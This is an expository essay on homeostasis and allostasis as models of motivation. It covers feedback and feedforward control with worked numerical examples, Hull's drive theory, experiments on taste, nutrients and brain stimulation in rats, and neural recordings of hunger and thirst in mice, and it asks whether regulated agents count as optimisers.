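# Homeostasis and allostasis as models of motivation, and whether regulated agents are optimisers

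## Regulators, optimisers and the question between them

Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep internal conditions such as temperature, blood sugar and water content within the limits that life requires. In its classical form, the body mainly corrects these conditions after they drift. Allostasis, a rival account from the 1980s, holds that the body mainly prepares for needs before they arise, and that the levels it defends shift with the demands it expects. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used both ideas to model motivation, or why an animal or a person does one thing rather than another. Economists and many computer scientists instead model an agent as maximising something, such as utility or reward. It is not obvious whether the regulatory and maximising models are competing theories or different notations for the same behaviour.

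### One meal, three descriptions

A woman eats lunch at one o'clock, leaves some rice on the plate, works through the afternoon and eats again at seven.

One can describe her day as the correction of a deficit. Her body uses energy between meals, and her blood glucose dips shortly before she eats. On this account, the dip is the deficit, hunger is the response to it, and she stops eating when the food has corrected it.

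Ramsay and Woods (2014) point out in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* that the same dip can also be described as preparation. Animals that expect a meal secrete insulin in advance, which limits the much larger rise in glucose after they eat. The small fall beforehand may therefore be part of getting ready to eat. Ramsay and Woods add that most meals begin because of habit, the hour, convenience or opportunity, rather than low available energy. On this reading, she eats at one because it is lunchtime, and the meal is for the afternoon ahead.

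An economist could describe her as maximising. On this account, she eats until something else is worth more to her than the next mouthful, and by seven food is worth more again. Ramsay and Woods recount experiments by the psychologist George Collier that fit this description. His rats readily changed the timing, size and number of their meals when food became harder to get, and Collier thought of them as economists who weighed food against their other activities. Their body weight also remained stable throughout.

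Because of that last detail, one animal can satisfy two of the descriptions at once. We also can't tell the descriptions apart by when the woman eats. The early insulin is evidence that preparation explains the dip, but it doesn't show what made her sit down to eat.

### The vocabulary

*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) uses a car's cruise control to illustrate most of the parts of a regulator. The *regulated variable* is the quantity the system acts to keep within limits, here the car's speed. The *set point* is the value the regulator compares it to, here the speed the driver has chosen. The *error* is the difference between the two. If the driver sets the control to 100 km/h and the car climbs a hill at 94, the error is 6 km/h. A circuit then opens the throttle, the car speeds up and the error shrinks. *Negative feedback* is any response to an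 error that reduces it.

In the simplest case the response is proportional to the error. The physiologist Harold Hammel wrote this down for body temperature in 1965, in a law that Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, reproduce:

R − R₀ = α (T − T_set)

Here R is the body's present metabolic rate, R₀ its resting rate, T the measured temperature and T_set the set point. For heat production the constant α must be negative, so that a body below its set point burns more fuel. A body one degree too cold produces twice as much extra heat as a body half a degree too cold. As the extra heat raises T, the right-hand side gets smaller and the body produces less extra heat.

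*Feedforward* is a response to a predicted disturbance, made before any error occurs. A cruise control would use feedforward if it used a map to detect an upcoming hill and opened the throttle before the car reached it. The body also uses feedforward. When a person walks into a cold room, sensors in the skin react before the body's core temperature changes, and blood vessels near the surface can already narrow to save heat.

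Bodies are harder to interpret than cars, and the first difficulty is identifying which variables they regulate. Modell and colleagues count a variable as regulated only if the system contains a sensor for it. Blood pressure qualifies because the large arteries contain pressure sensors. Heart rate does not, because nothing senses it directly, and it rises and falls to keep pressure steady. Similarly, Ramsay and Woods treat body fat, or something that tracks it closely, as a better candidate for the regulated variable than food intake, which people talk about as if it were regulated. Eating is then one of the means of regulating body fat. But a meal that helps to hold body fat steady also raises blood glucose, the concentration of the blood and body temperature, a conflict that Woods had earlier named the "eating paradox".

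The set point is even harder to find. In the car it is a signal in a circuit, but in most physiological systems nobody has found the equivalent. Ramsay and Woods use the term as a metaphor, meaning that the animal behaves as if it had a set point. The experimenter infers the value from what the animal defends. The experimenter observes the *defended level*, which is the value a variable returns to after a disturbance, whatever the mechanism.

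*Reward* and *utility function* come from the study of learning and choice. Reward is the signal that a learning agent is trained to accumulate. It may be a number in a computer program or, on some theories, a pattern of activity in the brain, and it need not feel like anything. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent's choices maximise the expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose the woman's utility function assigns 10 to a curry, 6 to a sandwich and 0 to no dinner. The curry house is open on half of all evenings, and if she finds it closed she gets no dinner. Setting out for the curry therefore has an expected value of 5, so she makes the sandwich. The numbers summarise a pattern in her choices, and she does not have to feel them or work them out.

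### From the internal environment to allostasis

The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in 1878 that birds and mammals can live freely in changing surroundings because their tissues sit in an internal environment of blood and other fluids that the body keeps stable. Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926 for the reactions that preserve this stability. As Bechtel and Bich relate, he chose the Greek root for "similar" over the one for "same" to allow for variation, and his example, blood glucose, has a normal range of 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre.

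Cannon wrote mostly about processes inside the body. Woods and Ramsay (2007), in *Homeostasis*, credit the psychobiologist Curt Richter with extending the idea to behaviour. Clark Hull soon built a general theory of learning on bodily drives, and from then on homeostasis was a theory of motivation as well as physiology.

The idea of the feedback loop came from engineering. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that purposeful behaviour in both machines and animals requires negative feedback from the goal. Wiener later wrote in *Cybernetics*, the book that gave the field its name, that the body must contain "an assembly of thermostats" and other automatic controls, enough to run a large chemical plant. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine on the same principle, the Homeostat, which Asaro dates to 1947 in *An historical essay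 on cybernetics*. Its four interconnected units searched for a pattern of electrical currents that would remain stable despite outside disturbance.

In *Allostasis*, Sterling and Eyer (1988) introduced the term as a rival to "homeostasis" and defined it as "stability through change". Peter Sterling describes its origins in his chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*, edited by Schulkin (2004). While canvassing door to door in poor Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s, he noticed how many people had the sagging faces and limps that strokes cause. Joseph Eyer, a fellow biologist and activist, had gathered evidence linking stroke and high blood pressure to migration, unemployment, segregation and other social disruption. Sterling and Eyer wanted a word for regulation in which the body's variables change ahead of demand.

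How new allostasis was depends on what homeostasis meant. As Sterling describes it, homeostasis holds each variable at a set point by correcting errors. Bechtel and Bich reply that this picture comes from the cyberneticists, and that Bernard and Cannon held a broader view that could accommodate most of what the critics wanted to add. Ramsay and Woods likewise find no invariant set point in either man's work. Even the cyberneticists knew about prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and Wiener said much the same of people shooting ducks. But those examples concern movement, and when Wiener discussed the inside of the body, he wrote about thermostats. A leading physiology textbook still described the internal environment as "static, or constant" in 1982. So Sterling and Eyer were attacking a view that people held and taught, even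 if Cannon was not one of them.

### Three questions that look like one

Arguments about whether people are "really" maximisers tend to mix separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. For example, some argue that the body holds its glucose near a set point, so people seek balance, so nobody maximises utility. Each "so" in that argument moves to a different question.

Physiologists study how the body regulates itself by finding sensors, cutting nerves, measuring hormones and watching what happens when they push a variable away from its usual value. The dispute between homeostasis and allostasis is mostly about how this regulation works.

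The evidence about what people pursue comes from what they choose when they have options and what they report about their lives. Physiology constrains what they pursue but doesn't fully determine it. For example, a climber whose body keeps its temperature near 37°C may still choose to spend her holiday on a glacier.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables within physiological limits. His example is a kitten that walks up to a fire and gets burned, or sits too far away and stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away as it flares, which keeps its skin temperature steady. Ashby thought the same account would cover much of normal adult human behaviour, perhaps all of it. Ramsay and Woods object to this sort of extension. They think that applying homeostasis to stress in social groups or to living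 up to one's values, as other writers have done, dilutes an idea that Cannon meant for variables on which survival depends.

The objection seems right, though it doesn't show that a homeostatic theory of human choice is false. An experimenter can measure skin temperature and establish its limits before watching the cat. When somebody explains a change of career as the restoration of balance, it is often unclear which variable was out of balance or what evidence would have counted against the explanation. A defender of the theory has to name the variable in advance.

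*Can an observer describe a regulating system as a maximiser, and would that reveal anything about its workings?* This question is partly conceptual. An observer can define any thermostat's utility as minus the distance between the room's temperature and the set point. The thermostat then "maximises utility", in the sense that it acts to bring this number up towards zero, but the observer has learned nothing new about its wiring. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* gives an even simpler example. When a pendulum is pushed to either side, a force develops that moves it back towards the centre. Ashby remarks that a medieval scholar would have said the pendulum seeks the centre. He accepts "goal-seeking" as a fair description of any stable system, including a pendulum, as long as the term isn't taken to imply anything metaphysical.

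Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished studying an object from outside, by relating its inputs to its outputs, from studying its internal organisation. They treated purpose as part of the outside view, as something an observer may read into behaviour, but they were stricter than Ashby about which objects qualify. They required purposeful behaviour to draw on the object's own source of energy, which would rule out the pendulum, because its swing only returns the energy of the push.

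A regulated agent can appear to maximise a quantity that it never calculates. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated animal with two needs, warmth and water. For each need, the program computes an error, the absolute difference between the desired and the actual state. The errors feed two simulated groups of neurons that inhibit each other, and the more active group has more influence over where the agent goes. To judge the agent's performance, the researchers calculated a stability score, which is higher the closer the internal states stay to their desired values. The agent itself neither calculates this score nor uses it to compare courses of action, although an observer might well say that it acts to maximise stability. The paper also discusses other researchers' models, in which agents select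 their regulatory behaviour by maximising a reward. The two kinds of agent could follow similar paths and still behave differently when somebody changes the environment or tampers with a sensor.

Evolution adds another way to confuse the levels. In his chapter in Schulkin, Sterling says the goal of regulation is fitness under natural selection rather than constancy. This may explain well why bodies have the regulators they have, but it doesn't imply that anything in the body represents fitness, let alone searches for ways to increase it. Researchers disagree about how much internal representation and search the definition of "optimiser" should require.

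### Why it matters to a designer

Suppose an artificial agent's objective is to maximise the money in an account. A larger total is always better, so the agent always has a reason to keep acting. Now suppose the objective is to keep a tank of water at 20°C. At 20°C the error is zero, and no state of the tank scores better than that. An objective with a highest attainable value of this kind is a *bounded objective*. Bounded objectives are appealing because a regulator, unlike a maximiser of an unbounded quantity, seems to reach a point at which it is done, much as a person who is full stops eating with food still on the plate.

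A regulator does not necessarily stop working when its error reaches zero. Modell and colleagues warn students against picturing a homeostatic mechanism as a switch that turns off once the variable is back in place. The control signals are always present, and they continue to set the output of the heart, lungs and kidneys when there is no error. The tank also loses heat all night, so its regulator has to keep replacing it. A regulator that predicts can also act before any error appears, to guard against a fault that might occur tomorrow or next year. How much it would do depends on how far ahead it looks and what it can do to make the tank safer.

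## How a set point moves behaviour: error correction and drive

When a person's blood oxygen suddenly drops, sensors detect the fall and signal the brain areas that control breathing. The person breathes faster, and their blood oxygen rises again. Ramsay and Woods give this as an example of negative feedback. The steps are the same as in the cruise control, and they form a loop because the error speeds up breathing, which changes the oxygen level the sensors measure next.

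### Why the variable can settle short of its set point

A loop like this need not bring the variable all the way back to its set point. Suppose the set point is 100, the variable starts there and loses 2 units an hour, and each hour the system restores half of the error it measured at the start of that hour. In the first hour there is no error to correct, so the variable falls to 98. In the second hour it loses another 2 and regains 1, which leaves 97. It then falls to 96.5, then 96.25, and so on towards 96, where the error is 4 and the system restores the same 2 units that the variable loses each hour.

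This is *proportional control*, the same rule as in Hammel's law for body temperature, and engineers call the fraction of the error that the system restores the *gain*. The error that remains is

standing error = loss / gain = 2 / 0.5 = 4

The system can't close this gap, because it responds only to error. If the variable were at 100, the system would do nothing and the variable would start to fall again. A higher gain narrows the gap, but only up to a point. The variable settles at 98 with a gain of 1, but with a gain of 2 it swings between 98 and 100 for ever.

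This matters when inferring a set point from an animal's behaviour. An experimenter who disturbs this system will see it return to 96, so its defended level is 96 although its set point is 100. If the loss doubles to 4 units an hour, the defended level drops to 92 but the set point stays at 100. The experimenter could work out the set point by measuring the defended level at several rates of loss and extrapolating to zero loss, provided that the system has a set point and not just a settling point, where opposing flows happen to balance.

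The gap disappears if the system also adds up its past errors and responds to the total, which is *integral control*. Suppose the system has settled at 96 and now starts keeping a running total of its errors. Each hour it restores a tenth of this total as well as half of the current error. The total grows while the variable is below 100, so the response grows too, and after about ten hours the variable is back at 100. It overshoots very slightly, and then the total settles at 20. A tenth of 20 is 2, so the system now replaces the whole loss with no error.

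The stored total can also make the controller overshoot. If there is no food for a day, an integral controller of food intake keeps adding up errors it can't correct. When food returns, the large total causes overeating.

### Hull's theory of drive

The body has a built-in response to low blood oxygen, but a hungry rat has no reflex for pressing a lever in a laboratory cage. It has to learn that pressing the lever brings food. Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) tried to explain how a bodily error, such as a shortage of energy, could select an action that the body has no reflex for.

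Hull started from biological needs, such as a shortage of food or water. A need produces a *drive*, a state that grows with the need and makes the animal act. (Later theorists made drive an explicit function of the distance from a set point.) Drive energises whatever habits the situation calls up, including useless ones. Hull wrote this as a product:

E = D × H

Here E is the strength of the tendency to respond, D is the drive and H is the strength of the habit. If D is 0.1 in a fed rat and 0.8 in a hungry one, the hungry rat's tendency to press the lever is eight times as strong, even though both have learned the habit equally well. Each need also produces its own internal stimuli, such as a dry mouth. These let the animal tell thirst from hunger and favour responses that have relieved its current need before.

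The habit grows stronger when a response reduces the drive. A rat that presses a lever, eats and becomes less hungry is more likely to press it the next time it is hungry in that cage. On this theory, reward is only the reduction of a drive. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) summarised the classical view that pain drives behaviour and that learning based on pain reduction directs it.

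Hull's theory predicts that animals will work harder the longer they have gone without something and stop when they have had enough. Any loop that responds to an error would produce the same behaviour. Hull's more distinctive claim was that animals learn only from events that reduce a need, and most of the experiments that damaged the theory tested that claim.

The prediction about deprivation held up fairly well. Verplanck and Hayes's *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* notes that rats eat and drink more than their previous average after long periods without food or water. In the 1960s, Beck and Ellis's *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats* found that hungry rats pressed a bar an average of 27.9 times for a strong sugar solution and 7.8 times for water at the start of their sessions. Thirst made water more effective as a reward.

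However, Verplanck and Hayes note that animals without water eat less than usual and that hungry animals drink little. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive that energises all behaviour. A defender of Hull could answer that dry food makes a thirsty animal thirstier, so the animal has learned not to eat when it feels the internal stimuli of thirst.

### Nutrients without taste

A normal meal provides both a taste in the mouth and nutrients in the gut. If reward is the reduction of a need, the nutrients alone should be rewarding.

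In 1962 Alan Epstein and Philip Teitelbaum ran a tube through each rat's nose and into its stomach, and let the rat press a bar to pump in liquid food. The rats fed themselves this way without tasting or smelling the food, and they pressed more when the experimenters diluted it. This looks like a very pure form of error correction, with an arbitrary learned action as the response.

Garvin Holman then tried to repeat the result and failed. Sclafani (2016) recounts in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* that Holman traced the difference to the temperature of the food. Epstein and Teitelbaum had kept their perishable diet cold, so the rats could feel it as it passed through the tube in the nose and throat. Holman's rats also pressed for cold food through a nasal tube, but they were much less likely to press if the food was warm, or if the tube entered the body lower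 down and bypassed the throat.

A few rats fed themselves under those conditions, but they licked and gnawed the bar, and Holman wrote that they "looked as if they were 'eating' the bar". When he used a retractable bar that left little chance to lick, the rats did not press for food at all. He then added a weak saccharin solution, and the rats pressed for the saccharin and the stomach food together, though they would not work for the saccharin alone. Holman concluded that nutrients in the stomach probably don't reward bar-pressing directly, and that they change how rewarding the accompanying sensations in the mouth are.

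Holman's rats could still learn from the nutrients. On some days they drank one flavour of saccharin solution for five minutes and then received eggnog through the stomach tube. On the other days they drank a second flavour and received water. In a later test without infusions, the flavour paired with eggnog made up about 65% of what they drank in the first twenty minutes. Holman had designed the study to test Hull's theory, and this result fits it, because the rats were hungry and the eggnog fed them.

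But later experiments showed that the hunger was unnecessary. Sclafani and a colleague gave rats unlimited chow, so they had no shortage to correct, and paired one flavour with infusions of a starch derivative. The rats came to prefer that flavour 96% of the time, and the preference lasted through 4 to 40 days of testing without the infusions. Energy was also unnecessary, since hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose that their bodies couldn't use as fuel. They did not learn to prefer a flavour paired with fructose, which does contain calories. Sclafani attributes the difference to a transporter molecule in the gut that binds glucose but not fructose.

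The glucose result counts against Hull's theory but fits a feedback loop quite well, because a loop can respond only to what its sensors measure. In ordinary food, whatever activates the glucose sensor usually supplies energy too.

When Sclafani wrote, it was still unclear whether an infusion alone could reward an action. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues had trained hungry mice to lick a dry metal spout for infusions of fat into the stomach. When the researchers varied the fat concentration from 7.5% to 30%, the mice changed their licking so that they took in roughly the same number of calories each hour. This is good evidence that mice can regulate their calorie intake without tasting the food. But licking a spout also produces sensations in the mouth, and Sclafani points out that nobody had yet run the test with Holman's retractable bar.

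Other animals regulated their intake much less well when food bypassed the mouth. Researchers gave dogs a full day's calories through a vein and also let them eat as they liked. The dogs kept eating their usual amounts and soon became obese. If they had stopped eating when their need for energy was met, they would have eaten very little.

### Taste without nutrients

Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby had already run the opposite test in 1950. Their hungry rats learned to work for saccharin, which tastes sweet, even though it has no calories and passes through the body chemically unchanged.

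Hull's supporters could reply that sweetness is a learned reward. Rats have eaten sweet foods that reduced their hunger, so the taste might have become rewarding by association. Such a reward should wear off as the rat learns that saccharin never feeds it. Sheffield and Roby argued that it doesn't wear off in hungry rats. Because water is itself a reward, a later experiment replaced the saccharin solution with dry pellets of saccharin and clay. Rats ran down an alley for the pellets and showed no sign of losing interest after 250 trials.

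Another defence is that saccharin may do something useful in the body after all, but its effect on blood glucose would add to a hungry rat's need. *Conditioned Hypoglycemia* found that saccharin alone lowers a rat's blood glucose, which leaves a hungry animal with less available fuel. The paper's explanation is that the rat's body has learned to prepare for sugar when it tastes something sweet, because sweet tastes have usually come before sugar. The response also faded when rats had saccharin for a long time, while the rats in the alley kept running.

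Hull's supporters had one better reply, which was to separate drive from need. A sweet taste might briefly reduce hunger without relieving the shortage of energy, in which case saccharin would reduce the drive but not the need. Saccharin experiments alone can't easily rule this out, because their only measure of the drive is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Reward without food or taste

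The experiment that most damaged the drive version of the theory began with a surgical error. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds, a psychologist with almost no experience of brain surgery, placed his first electrode well forward of its target. He let the rat wander on a table top and occasionally switched on the current. When he did so while the rat was in one corner, it kept returning there, and when he chose a different corner, the rat's preference changed to match.

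Olds and Milner (1954) then reported, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, that rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. Olds's later article gives the rates. With the current off, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, mostly by accident, and five times or fewer in each later hour. Rats with a rewarding electrode pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 at the best sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, fell asleep, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed a more painful electric grid for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would cross to eat.

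The effect of stimulation varied by site. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, stimulation made rats seek more of it at 36 points, made them avoid it at 11, and had no motivational effect at the rest. Some rats with electrodes near the front of the brain also slowed down a great deal over a full day, which Olds took to be genuine satiation.

The classical theory held that a drive is a mass of stimulation arriving in the brain, and that reward is a reduction in that stimulation. Olds's rats, however, worked for an electric current that added stimulation. This contradicts the theory as stated, but an obvious repair is to suppose that the current imitates the signal the brain normally receives when a drive falls. The rat would then get the relief of a meal without eating.

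Rewarding brain stimulation can make rats eat more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is rewarding because it reduces hunger. Olds gave rats stimulation that they had not triggered themselves and measured how much they ate. The places in the hypothalamus where this increased eating were usually the same places where rats stimulated themselves at extremely high rates. One rat, with an electrode further forward, ate almost 50% more during stimulation and pressed a lever more than 1,000 times an hour to get it. In the 1960s, other researchers found that stimulation at rewarding sites could make rats suddenly start to eat, drink or mate.

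Olds mentioned two possible defences of Hull's theory. The stimulation might reduce some competing drive and so free the rat to eat, or the current might reach both a drive area and a separate reward area next to it. The second is plausible, since his electrodes seemed to excite cells at least half a millimetre away and a rat's brain is small. But accepting a separate reward area would be a large concession, because Hull's theory has no role for one.

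### Incentive theories

At some stimulation sites, the rats pressed faster when they were hungry. One rat averaged 200% more presses when hungry at a current of 10 microamperes, though the difference disappeared at higher currents. There was no food available, so hunger seemed to make the stimulation itself more rewarding.

Several theories developed from the late 1960s onwards start from this kind of effect. Robert Bolles argued that animals act on what they expect to get rather than on drives. Dalbir Bindra added that a signal for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract. Frederick Toates then reintroduced the role of the body, arguing that the attraction of a food, or of a signal for food, depends on the animal's internal state at that moment. The smell of bread is therefore more attractive to a hungry person than to someone who has just had lunch.

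People's ratings of tastes show the same interaction. Bedard (1989) reviews experiments in which people rated sweet and other tastes when hungry and when full. Being full made the tastes less pleasant but no less intense. The physiologist Michel Cabanac named this change in pleasantness *alliesthesia*.

Experimenters can test the two kinds of theory against each other by giving rats signals for hunger and signals for food. If hunger pushes rats to eat, a place where they have often been hungry should bring back some of the hunger and make them eat more, but it usually doesn't. A signal that accompanied food while the rats were hungry, however, can later make them eat when they are full.

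Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan taught rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea in their mouths whenever a metal lever appeared. The rats hated the water and shrank away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium overnight, a state the rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it before they had tasted the salt again.

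Hull's theory has trouble here because the rats had no useful habit for the drive to energise. Salt had never relieved a need for them, and the only response they had learned to the lever was to avoid it. On Toates's account they needed no new learning, because they already knew that the lever signalled salt, and the sodium shortage changed how much they valued it.

Berridge also distinguished wanting a reward from liking it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do, which gives a rough measure of liking. When his group destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in rats' brains, the rats still licked their lips at sugar but no longer tried to eat. Stimulation that made rats eat eagerly did not make them lick their lips more than usual. So Olds's rats may have wanted the current intensely without getting much pleasure from it.

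### What is left of the set point

These findings count against Hull's account of what pushes an animal to act and what teaches it, but not against the feedback loop. Berridge's review, *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004), treats homeostasis and set points as separate from drive reduction, with good reason, because the salt-depleted rat is still correcting an error. Its body detects the loss of sodium, salt becomes attractive, the rat eats some if it can, and the attraction fades as the shortage shrinks. The loop works by changing the value of salt, and it doesn't require the rat to be driven by discomfort or to have learned from past relief.

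The body's error no longer determines the response by itself. The earlier system had a set point of 100, a loss of 2 units an hour and a gain of 0.5. If tempting food is always in view and adds 3 units an hour to what the animal eats, whatever its error, the variable settles at 102. At that level, the system's correction reduces the extra 3 units an hour to 2, which matches the loss. An experimenter would see an animal defending 102 and might conclude that its set point had gone up.

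Hunger and thirst may sometimes drive behaviour by being unpleasant. When researchers switched on neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that cause eating, the mice later avoided flavours they had tasted during the stimulation. Mice will also work to switch off neurons that make them drink. Both results suggest an unpleasant state that the animal wants to end, much as Hull thought. But another group found that mice would work to switch the hunger neurons on, so the unpleasantness may depend on how the experimenter stimulates the neurons.

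Even if hunger is always unpleasant, Hull's theory has two gaps. First, an animal often has several needs at once, and the theory gives no mathematical basis for how the animal selects an action, as Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) point out in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. Second, animals also eat when they have no deficit, because they will need the food later. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) argues that the animal's present internal state alone can't explain this. The explanation must also include what food is around, how hard it is to get, and what the animal has learned to expect.

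## How anticipation changes regulation: the allostatic account

An error-correcting regulator acts only in response to an error, which is why the variable in the earlier example settled at 96, four units short of its set point. In *Allostasis: a model of predictive regulation*, Peter Sterling (2012) restates the case that he and Eyer first made in 1988. He accepts that feedback loops are everywhere in physiology, but argues that regulation has to be efficient and that waiting for errors is inefficient. He concludes that the body must regulate itself mostly by predicting needs and meeting them before they arise.

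### Sterling's case for prediction

Sterling claims four advantages for prediction. The most obvious is that errors become smaller and less frequent.

Prediction also lets the body match the capacities of its organs. Lung capacity is wasted if the heart can't circulate all the oxygen the lungs take up, and an organ that has to handle unexpected demands alone needs a large safety margin. If the brain prepares all the organs together, none becomes a bottleneck and each needs a smaller margin.

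Organs can share resources too. Before a run, the brain can divert blood to the muscles from the gut, which can spare it for an hour, so the body doesn't need enough blood to supply every organ fully at once. Sterling's slogan for this is "from each organ according to its ability, to each organ according to its need". Finally, the brain can remember its errors and use them to make fewer in future.

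Much of this preparation is behavioural. An animal saves energy by moving somewhere warmer before it cools, and it saves salt and water by moving somewhere cooler before it sweats. Sterling describes the brain as keeping "shopping lists" of the growing need for warmth, food, salt and water. All of these needs act through a common pathway. Something like anxiety pushes the animal until it has met the need. Something like pleasure then relaxes it, but fades quickly to make way for the next anxiety.

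The stick resembles Hull's drive, except that it can push an animal towards something it doesn't need yet. Sterling also uses the scheme to explain addiction, though this is far more speculative than his physiology. He argues that people in modern life have fewer kinds of small pleasure and work less for them, so each one satisfies less and people need larger portions.

### A forecast in the numerical example

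The earlier system had a set point of 100, a loss of 2 units an hour and a gain of 0.5. Suppose it now also forecasts this loss and adds 2 units each hour to offset it, whatever its error. If it starts at 100, it loses 2, adds 2 and stays at 100. The error is always zero, so the feedback adds nothing.

Now suppose the forecast is false and no loss comes. In the first hour the variable rises to 102. In the second hour the forecast adds another 2 units and the feedback removes half of the excess, which leaves 103. The variable then rises to 103.5, then 103.75, and so on towards 104, where the feedback removes the same 2 units an hour that the forecast adds. In general,

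standing error = (loss − forecast) / gain

With no forecast, this reduces to the earlier formula. With a forecast of 2 and no loss, the error is −4, so the variable is 4 units above the set point. An inexact forecast can still help. When the loss is 2, any forecast between 0 and 4 leaves the variable closer to 100 than no forecast would.

Anticipation therefore improves accuracy but risks a new kind of error, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the loss occurs. Suppose the loss of 2 units an hour continues all day on some days and does not occur on others, and ignore the few hours the variable takes to settle. If 96 and 104 are equally bad, forecasting a loss of 2 every day is better than making no forecast only if the loss occurs on more than half of the days. If 96 is five times as bad as 104, the forecast is better if the loss occurs on more than one day in six.

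Anticipation brings regulation closer to maximisation. An error-correcting loop needs only a set point, but choosing a good forecast means weighing probabilities and consequences. The regulator need not do this weighing itself. It could follow a fixed rule that already reflects those probabilities and consequences because an engineer designed it that way or natural selection produced it.

Prediction is also harder to separate from error correction than it looks. The integral controller in the previous section returned its variable to 100 without an explicit forecast, but its running total of past errors in effect served as a forecast that the next hour's loss would be like the recent ones. If the loss suddenly stopped, the controller would keep replacing it for a while and push the variable up to about 103. So a very simple circuit can learn from past errors, which is the last of Sterling's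 four advantages.

### High blood pressure as a forecast

Sterling's main example is essential hypertension, persistently high blood pressure with no identifiable cause in any one organ. Lee (2019), in *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, puts it at 95% of cases of high blood pressure.

As Sterling describes it, the homeostatic account attributes high blood pressure to too much salt water in too small a set of blood vessels. Doctors therefore prescribe drugs that remove salt and water, widen the vessels and block the feedback loops that would undo these changes. Sterling thinks the cause is in the brain, which keeps predicting a need for high pressure, perhaps because the person has lived for years with danger or insecurity. The brain therefore makes the kidneys retain salt and water, tightens the vessels and increases the appetite for salt. On this view, the organs are working properly,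 and treatment should reduce the demands on the person and increase their sense of control, so that the brain predicts a need for lower pressure.

Lee sides with Sterling and collects observations that a purely local account has trouble explaining. People with normal, borderline and high blood pressure all have higher readings at work than at home or asleep. Some people have high readings only in the clinic, and others only outside it. Meditation and other mental techniques can lower blood pressure modestly.

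These observations are good evidence that the brain influences blood pressure, but weaker evidence that a prediction keeps it high for years, because pressure that rises at work could be a reaction to the work. Lee also argues that allostasis can explain why some people's blood pressure drops so sharply after a sudden shock that they faint. But if a threat can either raise or lower blood pressure, the theory must let us predict which will happen. Lee suggests that it may depend on a person's history of trauma, a possibility researchers could test.

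### Hunger that fades before the meal

Researchers can't easily find out what a patient's brain is predicting, but they can record from neurons in mice that are about to eat. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied the hypothalamic neurons that, when switched on, make full mice eat voraciously. They engineered these neurons to glow more brightly when active and measured the glow through an optical fibre in the brain.

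When Chen and colleagues gave a pellet of chow to mice that had fasted overnight, the signal from these neurons fell by 37% within five minutes, and most of the fall came in the first 20 seconds or so. They timed the first bite from video and found that 96% of the change had happened by then. They had expected the neurons' activity to fall gradually as a hungry mouse ate, because the standard view was that these neurons track hormones and nutrients in the blood.

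The response depended on what the mouse had found and how hungry it was. A pellet-sized rubber stopper had little effect, and so did chow when the mice were already full. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% even in full ones. When fasted mice could see and smell peanut butter in a container but not eat it, the signal fell by 39%. The smell alone, from peanut butter hidden under the cage, lowered it by only 12%, and that effect disappeared within eight minutes.

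If the fall is a prediction that the mouse is about to eat, it should reverse when the food disappears. When Chen and colleagues took the chow away after two minutes, the activity climbed back, but roughly ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

The neurons that make mice eat become less active when a mouse finds food. One proposal is that this fall stops the mouse from searching for food it has already found. That doesn't explain why the mouse then eats, since the neurons are quiet by the time it starts. Mice may eat because they have learned that hunger returns if they find food and don't eat it. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* supports another explanation, that the neurons' earlier activity continues to promote eating after they go quiet.

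So these neurons respond in advance, but the experiment doesn't show that this response keeps a mouse's energy stores steadier. The 2025 study *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* reports that food smells activate a different group of neurons in mice, and that these neurons reduce eating.

### Thirst that ends before the blood changes

Drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water has much effect on the blood, yet animals stop at about the right amount. A mouse that kept drinking until its blood returned to normal would by then have a lot of water still to absorb.

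Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, looked for the explanation in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the blood. They used the same optical method to record from its thirst neurons. A night without water made the neurons more active. When the mice could drink again, this activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute, but blood samples showed no change even after five minutes. The mice stopped drinking when the neurons' activity returned to baseline. When the researchers silenced the neurons with light, dehydrated mice did not drink. They resumed drinking about two minutes after the light went off.

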